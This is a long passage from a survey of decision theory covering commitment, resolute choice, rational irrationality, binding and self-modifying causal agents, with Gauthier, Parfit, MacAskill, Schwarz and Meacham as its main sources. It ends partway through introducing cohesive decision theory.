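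One response is that the farmer should get himself to believe, falsely, that returning the help would be rational. Gauthier replies that a way of deliberating shouldn't be judged only by the acts it selects, because it also affects which acts are possible, including whether someone can give a sincere assurance. He proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both effects, and that an act is rational if such deliberation supports it. The farmer should therefore help his neighbour, even though by then he would be better off not helping.

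Not every assurance binds, however. On Gauthier's test, an agent should keep a commitment if, when the time comes, it expects to be better off doing so than if it had given no assurance at all. He describes someone who promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. This promise fails the test, and he should break it, provided missing the meeting is only a minor inconvenience to the friend. An offer of $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 passes, assuming the object is worth $100 to the buyer. He should still pay the full amount, because sellers would not deal with a person who reneged on every offer he came to think excessive.

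Gauthier applies the test to the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A donor who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thought that drinking could not be rational, because by morning you either have the money or you don't. Gauthier thinks you should drink, because being ill with the million is better than never having formed the intention. He adds that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight, if that were the only way to convince the donor. Making up your mind to drink achieves the same result without the uncomfortable night.

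The test gives a different result for threats. Suppose one farmer tells another that he will stop maintaining their shared lane unless she does her part. If she still refuses, carrying out the threat leaves him with a ruined lane, which he likes less than maintaining it alone. He would be worse off than if he had never threatened her, so the threat fails. A rational agent who foresees this cannot make the threat sincerely. Gauthier had earlier defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence, and he accepts that his new account undermines that defence.

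The same test rules out some useful assurances. In another version of the harvest, mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and he learns which only after his neighbour has helped. Harvesting alone is worth 5. Assuring her of his help is therefore worthwhile in advance, with an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so by this test he should break it. He can sincerely promise to help only if mutual help turns out to be worth 8 to him. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour. She gets 9 if she does not help, so she refuses, and they lose a deal that both would have wanted.

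An updateless agent would help in the unlucky case, because the policy of helping whatever happens is worth 6.4 in advance, more than any other policy the neighbour would accept. Gauthier once held a similar view, on which an agent keeps a commitment if making it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. He gave this view up because the unlucky farmer now knows that the assurance made him worse off. Gauthier admits that, on his new view, a rational agent will be unable to make some commitments that would benefit it.

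Policies recover part of the loss. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. Gauthier says it should retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off than if it had never made that particular threat, provided it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. He excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, those that would lose more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. This reasoning lets past benefits justify a present loss. Parfit (2001) attacks it with a case in which someone must die over a coconut because his disposition once saved his life.

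### MacIntosh's dilemma

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh asks what a disposition to constrain oneself could be, since an agent who can revoke it will do so as soon as it has served its purpose. A disposition to return help serves the farmer best until his neighbour has helped him, after which a disposition to maximise straightforwardly serves him better. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition serves him best at the time, he should then drop his constraint and stay at home. His neighbour can work this out in advance, so the constraint never benefits him.

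The farmer could make his disposition irrevocable, perhaps through hypnosis or a very strong habit. His neighbour would then have good reason to trust him. But MacIntosh argues that the farmer would not be acting voluntarily when the time came, because the mechanism would produce his behaviour whatever he preferred. At most, he would have rationally arranged to behave irrationally. Gauthier wanted people to keep agreements freely and rationally, and on MacIntosh's view neither kind of disposition makes that possible.

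MacIntosh's own solution is for agents to change their preferences. Someone facing even a single prisoner's dilemma, with a player who can read their character, has reason to acquire a preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. It must be strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. If both players have it, they cooperate, which is better than both defecting even by their original preferences. They cooperate voluntarily, and they have no reason to revoke the preference because they no longer want what they would get by defecting. However, they are now simply maximising. On this reading, Gauthier has shown why self-interested people should come to care about fairness, and nobody ever acts against their preferences.

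MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, argues from this difficulty that Gauthier's theory "is really the same theory in different words". His example is a country that can deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would just add to the dead. The best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but once the attack has happened and the country has yet to respond, the best disposition is not to. The rule of acting on the best disposition therefore gives the same answer as ordinary maximisation if the agent applies it just before acting. MacIntosh, who credits the underlying objection to Mark Vorobej, thinks it would be ad hoc for Gauthier to let the agent apply the rule only before the attack.

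In a later paper, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem and argues that it affects the 1994 theory too. Gauthier had replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would lapse in this way is not deliberating in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that prevents this, because the agent's desires stay the same and still favour whichever intention now serves them.

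The charge is stronger against *Morals by Agreement* than against *Assure and Threaten*. The 1994 rule restricts the farmer to acts he could have intended when he gave his assurance, as long as the assurance has not proved foolish, so he cannot choose a new intention after his neighbour has helped. To argue that the farmer will still defect, MacIntosh must suppose that the farmer can also reconsider whether to keep using the rule. Updateless decision theory similarly blocks reconsideration, because the agent ranks policies once, by its earlier beliefs. But stipulating when the agent ranks policies does not explain why it should still follow that ranking now, which is the explanation MacIntosh wants.

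### Intentions that bind without forcing

Mintoff (2000), in *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, replies to the dilemma by arguing that an adequate account of rational intention leaves room for constraint that is both rational and voluntary. The reply works only if there is something between a disposition that the agent drops whenever it likes and a mechanism that it can't resist.

Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) draws on Michael Bratman's work on planning to show what this might be. Verbeek's Ulysses is on his way home from work and will pass a bar called the Sirens. He would now rather go home to dinner, but he expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. Deciding to go home rules out the bar as an option he should consider, but he can still go in. If he does, we can blame him for inconsistency, which would make no sense if the decision had physically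 removed the option. Without new information, a planner also does not reopen the question just because the time to act has come.

This answers the charge that an irrevocable disposition leaves no voluntary act, because Ulysses walks past the bar on purpose. It also explains why he needn't revoke his decision as soon as he wants a drink. Verbeek gives the decision this authority because Ulysses distrusts the judgement he will make outside the bar. He contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" and expects to change his mind in a few years. Mark has no reason to distrust his later judgement, so he shouldn't commit himself now to avoiding girls.

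By that standard, Gauthier's farmer is more like Mark than Ulysses. He will not be drunk, tempted or confused when he decides whether to help, and he will see correctly that staying at home is better for him. Any authority his plan has over that judgement must come from what he gains by being able to make such plans. Verbeek allows such reasons in principle, since he holds that the reasons for a plan can include considerations that no longer apply when the agent carries it out.

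A quicker argument leads to the same conclusion. A rational agent does not intend to do irrational things, as Mintoff notes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*. So if adopting an intention is rational, the intended act must have become rational too. But Kavka accepts the same premise and reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that because drinking the toxin is irrational, a rational agent can't simply decide to intend it. The premise links the rationality of the intention to that of the act, but it doesn't settle which should determine the other. The planning account shows that constraint can be voluntary, but someone who starts by judging the act will still deny that the constraint is rational.

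### Resolute choice

McClennen's theory is about agents whose preferences seem to change as they make a series of choices. The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, since the odds are nearly the same and the prize is much larger. Many of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing.

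No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of the two prizes, then preferring the 10% chance means that 0.10 · u(5) > 0.11 · u(1). Dividing by 0.11 gives (10/11) · u(5) > u(1), so the agent should also prefer the gamble to the certain million. Having both preferences violates the axiom of independence, which requires that an agent who prefers one prospect to another still does so when each is part of a larger lottery that is otherwise the same.

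The choices can also be put in sequence. The agent has an 11% chance of reaching a point where it can take either $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it doesn't reach that point, it gets nothing. At the start, planning to gamble gives it a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the sure money gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers the first plan. But if it reaches the choice, it will prefer the certain million.

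Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, describes the three kinds of chooser that McClennen compares. A myopic chooser follows whatever plan looks best at each point. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and considers only plans that it expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan it judges best at the start and keeps to it. In the Allais sequence they behave as follows:

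| Chooser | Plan at the start | Choice on reaching the decision | Prospect, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Gamble | Takes the $1 million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | Take the $1 million | Takes the $1 million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gambles | 10% chance of $5 million |

The myopic chooser can be exploited. If it holds a ticket with an 11% chance of $1 million, it will pay a small fee to exchange the ticket for the two-stage gamble. If it survives the first stage, it will pay again to exchange the gamble for the certain million. It has then paid twice for the prospect it started with. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and keeps its ticket, though it likes the ticket less than the gamble. It might pay $1,000 to have someone bind it to the gamble, which the resolute chooser gets without that fee.

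McClennen treats the agent at different times as if it were several people who might strike a bargain, and thinks it can plausibly be resolute when this benefits it both at the start and later on. The plain Allais sequence does not meet this condition, because the agent who reaches the choice prefers the certain million to the gamble it had planned to take. But if the alternative is to pay $1,000 for binding, the agent gambles either way, and at both times it would rather gamble without having paid. Gauthier claims that making up your mind has the same advantage over spending the night strapped to a couch. The case for resoluteness therefore seems stronger when the agent would otherwise have bound itself than when binding was never available.

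A resolute agent gives up separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible when the agent makes it. If someone offers it $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, with no earlier stage, it takes the million. At the end of the Allais sequence it has the same options but gambles. Only its history is different, and that history includes having faced an 89% chance of getting nothing.

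The economist Peter Hammond argued that agents who violate independence will fail to follow their own plans, and so can end up worse off than they might have been. McClennen accepts that agents should follow their plans, but points out that Hammond's argument also needs separability. Without separability, a resolute agent can keep preferences like Allais's and suffer none of the practical harm. McClennen concludes that violating separability is not irrational, since a requirement of rationality ought to help agents achieve their ends. A defender of separability can reply that when the agent comes to choose, gambling fails to achieve its ends, because at that point it would rather have the million.

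MacIntosh similarly asks McClennen why someone in a prisoner's dilemma who still wants the shortest jail term would keep a resolution to cooperate. McClennen answers that preferences over acts can depend on their context. In the 1988 paper he says that his rational agent never acts against the preferences it has, when it chooses, for the available acts. It does act against its preferences over outcomes considered separately from the plan. He therefore thinks "constrained maximizer" may be a misleading name for it. This brings McClennen closer to MacIntosh than to Gauthier. His agent departs from maximisation only if we value an act by the outcomes that can still follow from it.

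### Whether a single choice needs expected utility

Updateless agents also give up separability, since they let outcomes they have already ruled out affect what they do. Some people have recently argued that giving up separability removes the usual reason for having expected-utility preferences. If they are right, this is a problem for the view that updateless decision theory is ordinary maximisation applied to policies.

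The usual reason comes from money pumps, in which an agent accepts a series of trades one by one and ends up with less than it started with. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, they will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They then have C again and have lost three pence.

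*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such sequences to defend the axioms behind expected-utility theory. Completeness requires that an agent can compare any two prospects, and transitivity requires that these comparisons fit into a consistent order. Allais's preferences violate a third axiom, independence. Continuity rules out prospects so good or bad that even a small probability of them could not be traded against anything else. Because a resolute agent could refuse to take part in the sequence, the book also argues against resolute choice.

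*On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that the book's arguments all assume separability, so they have no force against an updateless agent. The objection can go further. Suppose an agent has one fixed prior and chooses one policy for its entire existence. Each policy gives it a single lottery over possible histories, and it picks the lottery it likes most. Its choices can't be inconsistent with each other, because it makes only one. But *There are no coherence theorems* explains that an agent can't count as maximising expected utility if its preferences violate any of the four axioms in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem. An agent could therefore be fully updateless without being an expected-utility maximiser.

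The Allais sequence supports this argument. An updateless agent with Allais's preferences compares two policies at the start, chooses to gamble, and gambles if it gets the chance. The agent never pays to switch, so nobody can use the sequence to exploit it. The case also limits the earlier result that ranking policies changes nothing when no predictor is involved. That derivation added up a separate expected utility for each observation, which an agent with Allais's preferences can't do. Such an agent will gamble if it ranks policies at the start but take the million if it decides only once it has the chance to gamble, even though the problem has no predictor.

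The argument works less well against transitivity. Suppose an agent with the cyclical preferences in Schwarz's example can choose between policies that end with A, B or C. For each policy, it prefers one of the others, so none is best. Choosing a whole policy at once protects it from paying three pence to go round in a circle, because it can see that this is worse than keeping C. But to choose a best policy, it still needs at least one available policy to which it prefers no other. This requirement is much weaker than the four axioms, though it is enough to rule out this cycle.

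Another possible defence of expected utility is the Complete Class Theorem, which concerns whole policies and does not depend on a sequence of trades. Roughly, the theorem is that a policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. Suppose one policy yields utilities of 10 and 0 in two possible states of the world, another yields 0 and 10, and a third yields 4 in both. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected utility of 5 in each state, so it dominates the third. No assignment of probabilities to the two states would make the third policy the best.

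However, the example uses the average of 10 and 0 as the value of the coin toss. An agent who breaks independence may prefer a certain 4 to the toss. The theorem cannot give such an agent a reason to accept independence, because valuing the toss at its average already assumes expected utility.

The argument from a single choice also applies fully only to an agent that settles everything at once. Gauthier's farmers and firms adopt commitments one at a time, as problems arise. Their commitments can conflict, and a clever trader could exploit the conflicts unless an earlier policy already covered them. Money pumps therefore still give these agents some reason to keep their preferences coherent across policies.

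Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares can keep expected utility as an assumption, and the argument does not show that it is false. But they need a reason to accept independence that does not rest on the danger of exploitation. One possible reason is that only one outcome of a lottery will happen, so the others cannot make it better or worse. An updateless agent can accept this about the value of outcomes and still deny that its choices should ignore what might have happened. It then has to explain why possibilities that do not affect an outcome's value should affect its choices.

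## The view that useful dispositions can produce irrational acts

Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it can still bring about, so they doubt that the updateless agent can explain why paying the driver is rational. They can agree that hitchhikers should, if possible, become the sort of people who pay, and still deny that it is rational for them to pay once they are safe in the city.

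### Rational irrationality

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends this view against Gauthier with an example named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Giving in may not save them, because the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him temporarily insane. While insane, he will be immune to threats and unable to call the police, so the robber will have nothing to gain by staying and less reason to kill anyone. Taking the drug is therefore rational, but while it lasts the man acts irrationally, beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

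Gauthier replies that this crazy behaviour is useful, since it convinces the robber, and so is rational on any view. Parfit then changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing. Gauthier still has to call it rational, because it results from a disposition that benefits the man overall, but Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

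The ordinary self-interest theory gives a more natural answer. Acquiring a disposition is an act, and it can be the best one available, so the man should take the drug. His acts under its influence are still irrational. He therefore can't be rational throughout, because refusing the drug would be irrational now and taking it will lead him to act irrationally later. Parfit accepts this, and thinks the man should take the drug because that is better for him.

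Gauthier made another argument in a dispute with the philosopher David Lewis over nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be irrational. Gauthier answered that if a policy is rational, the acts it requires cannot be irrational. Parfit replied that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition. In his view, the acts are unwelcome side effects, which someone can put up with without thinking them rational.

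Schelling's case is a stronger objection to Gauthier than to Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares. The robber reacts to the drug and not to the burning, so the best policy would be to take the drug and spare the manuscripts, if the drug allowed it. An updateless theorist can therefore agree with Parfit about the manuscripts. In the hitchhiker case, however, the driver reacts to a forecast of whether the hitchhiker will pay, and paying is the act in dispute. By Parfit's reasoning, the payment is a side effect like the burning, because the hitchhiker was rescued for his readiness to pay and would still have been rescued even if he now kept the money. Updateless theorists do not hold the rescue fixed when they suppose that he keeps the money.

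### Judging acts and dispositions separately

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill turns Parfit's distinction into a general proposal. He first distinguishes a standard for judging something from a method for doing it well. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would do badly, and rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early work better.

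MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares blur this difference. Causal and evidential decision theorists offer standards for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which theory would bring an agent the most utility over its life if the agent used it to make decisions, and then judge acts by whether they conform to that theory. Rule-consequentialists similarly judge sets of rules by their consequences, and acts by whether they follow the best set. That is a possible view, but MacAskill objects that it answers a question about what kind of agent to be, so presenting FDT as a rival to CDT is odd. He also doubts that FDT is the right answer to that question, because no human brain could carry out the calculations for any of these theories at every moment, and people do better with rough heuristics.

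MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, applies the same causal test to anything one wants to assess. The right act, disposition or set of rules is the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though the right disposition is to cooperate. This can happen if the person will face many such dilemmas, if cooperating now brings later chances to cooperate, or if others can read people's characters. MacAskill avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, whereas he thinks the disposition is rational and the act is irrational.

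The computer scientist Abram Demski replied in the comments that UDT, at least, is clear about what it assesses, since the prior expected value of a policy is well defined for a single agent facing a fully described problem. If he is right, the charge of confusion does not apply to UDT. But an updateless theorist still has to explain why belonging to a good policy makes an act rational, just as a rule-consequentialist has to explain why anyone should follow a good rule when breaking it would do more good.

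The two sides may disagree partly because they have different projects. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure suitable for highly capable AI systems, so they naturally asked what a designer should build. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) objects that decision theory is about which choices are rational, and that how to program an AI is a separate matter.

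However, global CDT does not always favour the disposition that updateless theorists want. If two identical agents are already in separate rooms, about to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody will read their characters again, the causal test favours each acquiring a disposition to defect. The extent to which causal theorists can claim the benefits of commitment therefore depends on when the agent acquires its disposition.

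### Binding oneself beforehand

An agent that knows it will face Newcomb's problem can try to commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many of his students favoured one-boxing because such a commitment would make it likely that the predictor puts a million dollars in the box. Few of these students were evidential theorists, and many agreed that their argument also applied when both boxes were transparent.

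Causal theorists agree, as long as the commitment comes before the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, a causal agent would pay up to $979,000 to be bound to one-boxing in advance, which is the difference in expected payoff between one-boxing and two-boxing. After the prediction, being bound would gain the agent nothing and cost it the $1,000 in box A, so it would want at least that much in compensation.

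Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. A causal theorist can reject that step, because binding oneself early causes the predictor to fill the box, while leaving the $1,000 later causes only the loss of $1,000. Yudkowsky's comparison with the harmless-smoking case supports her. A causal agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if offered it before the forecast, but would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke if offered it before any cancer develops. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to show that a predictor differs from an inborn condition in a way that matters for choice, but the causal agent needs only CDT to draw that distinction.

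Schwarz adds that binding, in the strict sense, turns the agent's later self into an automaton that carries out the earlier plan without deciding anything, so there is no later choice to call irrational. A strong disposition, by contrast, can still produce an irrational act. In Parfit's coconut case, an islander has made himself into someone who ignores threats, and his companion threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so he would lose almost nothing by giving in. If he can't bring himself to do so, Parfit says, the strength of his disposition may shield him from certain kinds of criticism, but it does not make his act rational. If he had instead locked all the coconuts in a safe that he could not open, there would have been no such act to criticize.

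Binding oneself in advance requires foresight and a means of doing it, and it can be burdensome. A hitchhiker who collapses in the desert may have no way to commit himself to paying later, and an agent that learns of Newcomb's problem only when it sees the boxes learns of it too late to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favour that an FDT agent does not need to bind itself.

### Wanting something else

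In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes another way for a causal maximiser to get many of the same benefits, which is to have different preferences. In his version of the twin case, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares only about herself should confess, by CDT. Now suppose she minds her clone's years as much as her own, so that what matters to her is the total:

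| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 1 + 1 = 2 years | 10 + 0 = 10 years |
| She confesses | 0 + 10 = 10 years | 5 + 5 = 10 years |

Silence is better if the clone is silent and no worse if the clone confesses, so it dominates confessing.

Weaker concern can also make silence the better choice, depending on what she expects the clone to do. If she gives the clone's years half the weight of her own, silence is better when the clone is silent (1.5 weighted years against 5) and worse when the clone confesses (10 against 7.5). She should stay silent only if she thinks there is more than a 5 in 12 chance that the clone will too.

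Schwarz treats blackmail similarly. Someone who would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit has reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will mostly leave him alone. Situations like these two were probably common in human evolution, but Schwarz argues that they need not have favoured creatures that choose as FDT recommends, because concern for others and a vengeful streak would have given creatures that follow CDT the same advantage. He recommends Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn for a fuller account.

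MacIntosh had suggested that agents should come to prefer cooperating, but his agents needed their own reasons to acquire that preference. Schwarz's agents can get theirs from evolution or a designer. They also need no warning, because they already have the preference when the occasion arises. Such preferences can still harm the agent. A proud man who refuses a blackmailer with poor judgement may be ruined. His refusal is rational according to CDT, given what he now wants, but a man without pride would have fared much better in that encounter.

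Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since nobody else's welfare is at stake. A strong enough dislike of taking the extra $1,000 would solve that too, but it would be a very strange taste, and it would break the stipulation that the agent cares only about money. The two methods therefore cover different ground:

| Puzzle | Binding beforehand | Different preferences |
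|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Works if he can bind himself in the desert and the driver can tell | Works if he would rather lose $1,000 than cheat the driver |
| Identical twin | Works if the agent binds itself before the copying | Works if the agent cares enough about its twin |
| Blackmail | Works if the blackmailer has yet to decide | Works if the agent is too proud to pay |
| Newcomb's problem, with opaque or transparent boxes | Works before the forecast | Works only with an odd dislike of the $1,000 |
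| Any of these, if the prediction comes before the agent can prepare | Fails | Works if the agent already has the preference |

Schwarz thinks the gap at Newcomb's problem matters little, because such situations "practically never" arise in a world like ours. He also concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives by following FDT, but this doesn't persuade him that its recommendations are correct.

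### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal agent that can rewrite the rule it uses for every later decision. At time 1, the agent may rewrite itself. At time 2, someone makes an exact copy of it. At time 3, each of the two agents may rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

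At time 1 the agent should turn itself into a cooperator, because its copy will then be a cooperator too, which raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If it hasn't done so by time 3, it should stay as it is, because rewriting itself can no longer affect the copy, and defecting will be worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does. The agent has the same preferences and applies the same causal test at both times, but the answer changes because rewriting its rule has different effects before and after the copying.

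Soares and Fallenstein infer that a causal agent changing its own decision rule would adopt the rule of always doing whatever would have looked best by the causal test at the time of the change. Arbital's *Son of CDT* applies this to the agent's successor in Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if she examined only the original agent and worked out from it what the successor would do.

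This split follows from what the new code can affect. If the forecast is based on the new code, building a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the box. If it is based on the old code, building a one-boxer doesn't affect the box and only gives up the $1,000, so a causal designer will include an exception for old forecasts. This holds even if the predictor foresaw the whole redesign, as a commenter points out beneath Joe Carlsmith's essay *can you control the past*. According to Arbital, any agents the successor later creates will keep the same cutoff, however long ago the original change happened.

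The exception can be expensive, as in a case Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A researcher has obtained an AI agent's original code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the agent would pay. Before she decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. It declines, because her forecast depends on the original code, which rewriting cannot affect, and if the virus does come, refusing will cost $50 million more than paying. If the agent were certain that the virus was coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being made into a refuser. The researcher can work this out from the code, so she releases the virus.

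### A theory that recommends its own replacement

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. An agent following CDT should stop using it for future predictors as soon as it can, and they take this as a sign that CDT is not the right account of rationality. Retro blackmail strengthens this objection, because the agent cannot fully repair the fault by its own standards. Greene (2018) gives a related reason for suspicion in *Success-First Decision Theories*. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and it is odd to think that being rational could too.

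According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the inconsistency over time and consider it rational. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle and concludes that in both you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

This position is consistent. A household can sensibly buy a lock to prevent future burglaries, though it would be foolish to buy one to prevent last week's. Its aims are the same in both cases, but it cannot affect a burglary that has already happened. The comparison is imperfect because the causal agent, unlike the household, has a reason to stop itself from reasoning this way later. Before the copying, it would pay to prevent a choice that it would otherwise make afterwards, and that would be correct by its own standard.

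Even so, CDT can recommend its own replacement without the replacement being true. In an early argument, Gauthier started from the ordinary self-interest theory and claimed that it would be in our interests to believe his theory instead. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, since the two conflict, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing. The same reasoning blocks a direct argument from CDT's advice to the truth of FDT. It does not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because they treat self-endorsement as an independent test that a good theory should pass.

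No theory passes that test in every possible world. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and an FDT agent about to enter it would have good reason to stop following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT endorses itself in fair problems, which reward agents for what they do or would do rather than for how they decide. The complaint against CDT therefore depends on counting Newcomb's problem as fair and MacAskill's case as unfair.

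Ahmed's challenge, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is more direct. The simplest argument for two-boxing is that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that any reason for accepting this principle is also a reason for accepting a similar one about sequences of choices. He then describes a sequence in which a causal agent violates the second principle, and concludes that the first is "completely unmotivated".

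A causal theorist can reply that agents make choices one at a time and cannot choose a sequence once they are partway through it. She and the policy theorists disagreed about this premise from the start, so the reply will not persuade them. It also leaves her with a consequence that Greene thinks she should accept openly, which is that if the rational act is to take both boxes, rational people can expect to end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. The predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so it does not reward irrationality as such.

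## The view that commitment is a separate requirement

Someone can agree with causal theorists that the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying the driver, and still hold that he ought to pay. He undertook to pay, or would have if he had thought about it, and perhaps he should be loyal to that undertaking even when doing so lowers his expected utility. On this view, loyalty is a requirement in addition to the theory of rational choice, so it does not compete with CDT or EDT. Some defenders of standard decision theory see no need for a further requirement, and blame certain disasters on an agent's inability to bind itself rather than on the rule it follows.

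### Eve and the apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, make this defence using a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. She is sure that taking one piece will not influence whether she takes any of the others.

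If Eve is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will lose Eden anyway. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more will not make her lose Eden. Either way, she does better to take the piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although refusing everything would have left her with 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve are open to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

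Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help if Eve can change her mind, because the next piece will still be worth taking when she gets there. She needs to bind herself perfectly, because if she kept even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the rest, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve makes no mistake and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others say, so the best he can do for Eve is to recommend taking piece 37.

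They also deny that Eve's choices could be irrational as a sequence if each is rational by itself. They argue that a norm for whole sequences could not motivate anyone, because people face decisions one at a time. But a commitment can bear on a single decision. Someone who has promised to repay a friend on Friday has a reason to hand over the money that day. The objection therefore does not apply to a norm of loyalty if a commitment to oneself can also provide such a reason.

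### The Binding Principle

This defence assumes what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result is not a mark against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. An agent can bind itself, in this sense, if it has an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan. Willpower alone is not enough, since an agent that always follows standard decision theory would never use its willpower to carry out a plan that violates that theory.

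The Binding Principle would excuse many apparent failures of CDT. Suppose Death has used a very reliable forecast of where a man will be tomorrow to write down a city, and will kill him if he is there. The man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and anyone still in the desert then will be eaten by jackals. As he walks towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so CDT recommends turning back towards Aleppo. The same thing happens on the way to Aleppo, and he wastes four hours going back and forth before hurrying to the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there, so the Binding Principle implies that the wasted time is no objection to CDT.

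Meacham rejects the principle because giving someone a new option changes the problem. The man would also do better if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't foresee, which would give him an even chance of surviving, but that doesn't help to assess the advice CDT gives a man who has no such coin. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, makes a similar point about the hitchhiker. With enough charm, he could persuade the driver to rescue him whatever she predicted, but it would be odd to conclude that she leaves him behind for his lack of charm, when she does so because she expects him not to pay.

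Meacham does accept the weaker principle that a bad result does not count against any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without the agent binding herself. To show that this principle doesn't protect standard decision theory, he needs a rule that lets agents like Eve avoid bad results even when they cannot bind themselves.

### Cohesive decision theory

His example is cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an available act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, its current utilities and its options. Let ic(w : S) be the agent's initial degree of belief in the possible world w on the supposition that it follows S, and let iu(w) be the initial utility of w. The strategy's cohesive expected utility is

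CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where the sum is over all possible worlds. The agent should perform the act picked out by a strategy for which this value is highest. The colon can stand for either evidential or causal supposition, so the theory has a version of each kind.

Meacham also gives a second formula, for agents who are unsure what their initial beliefs were:

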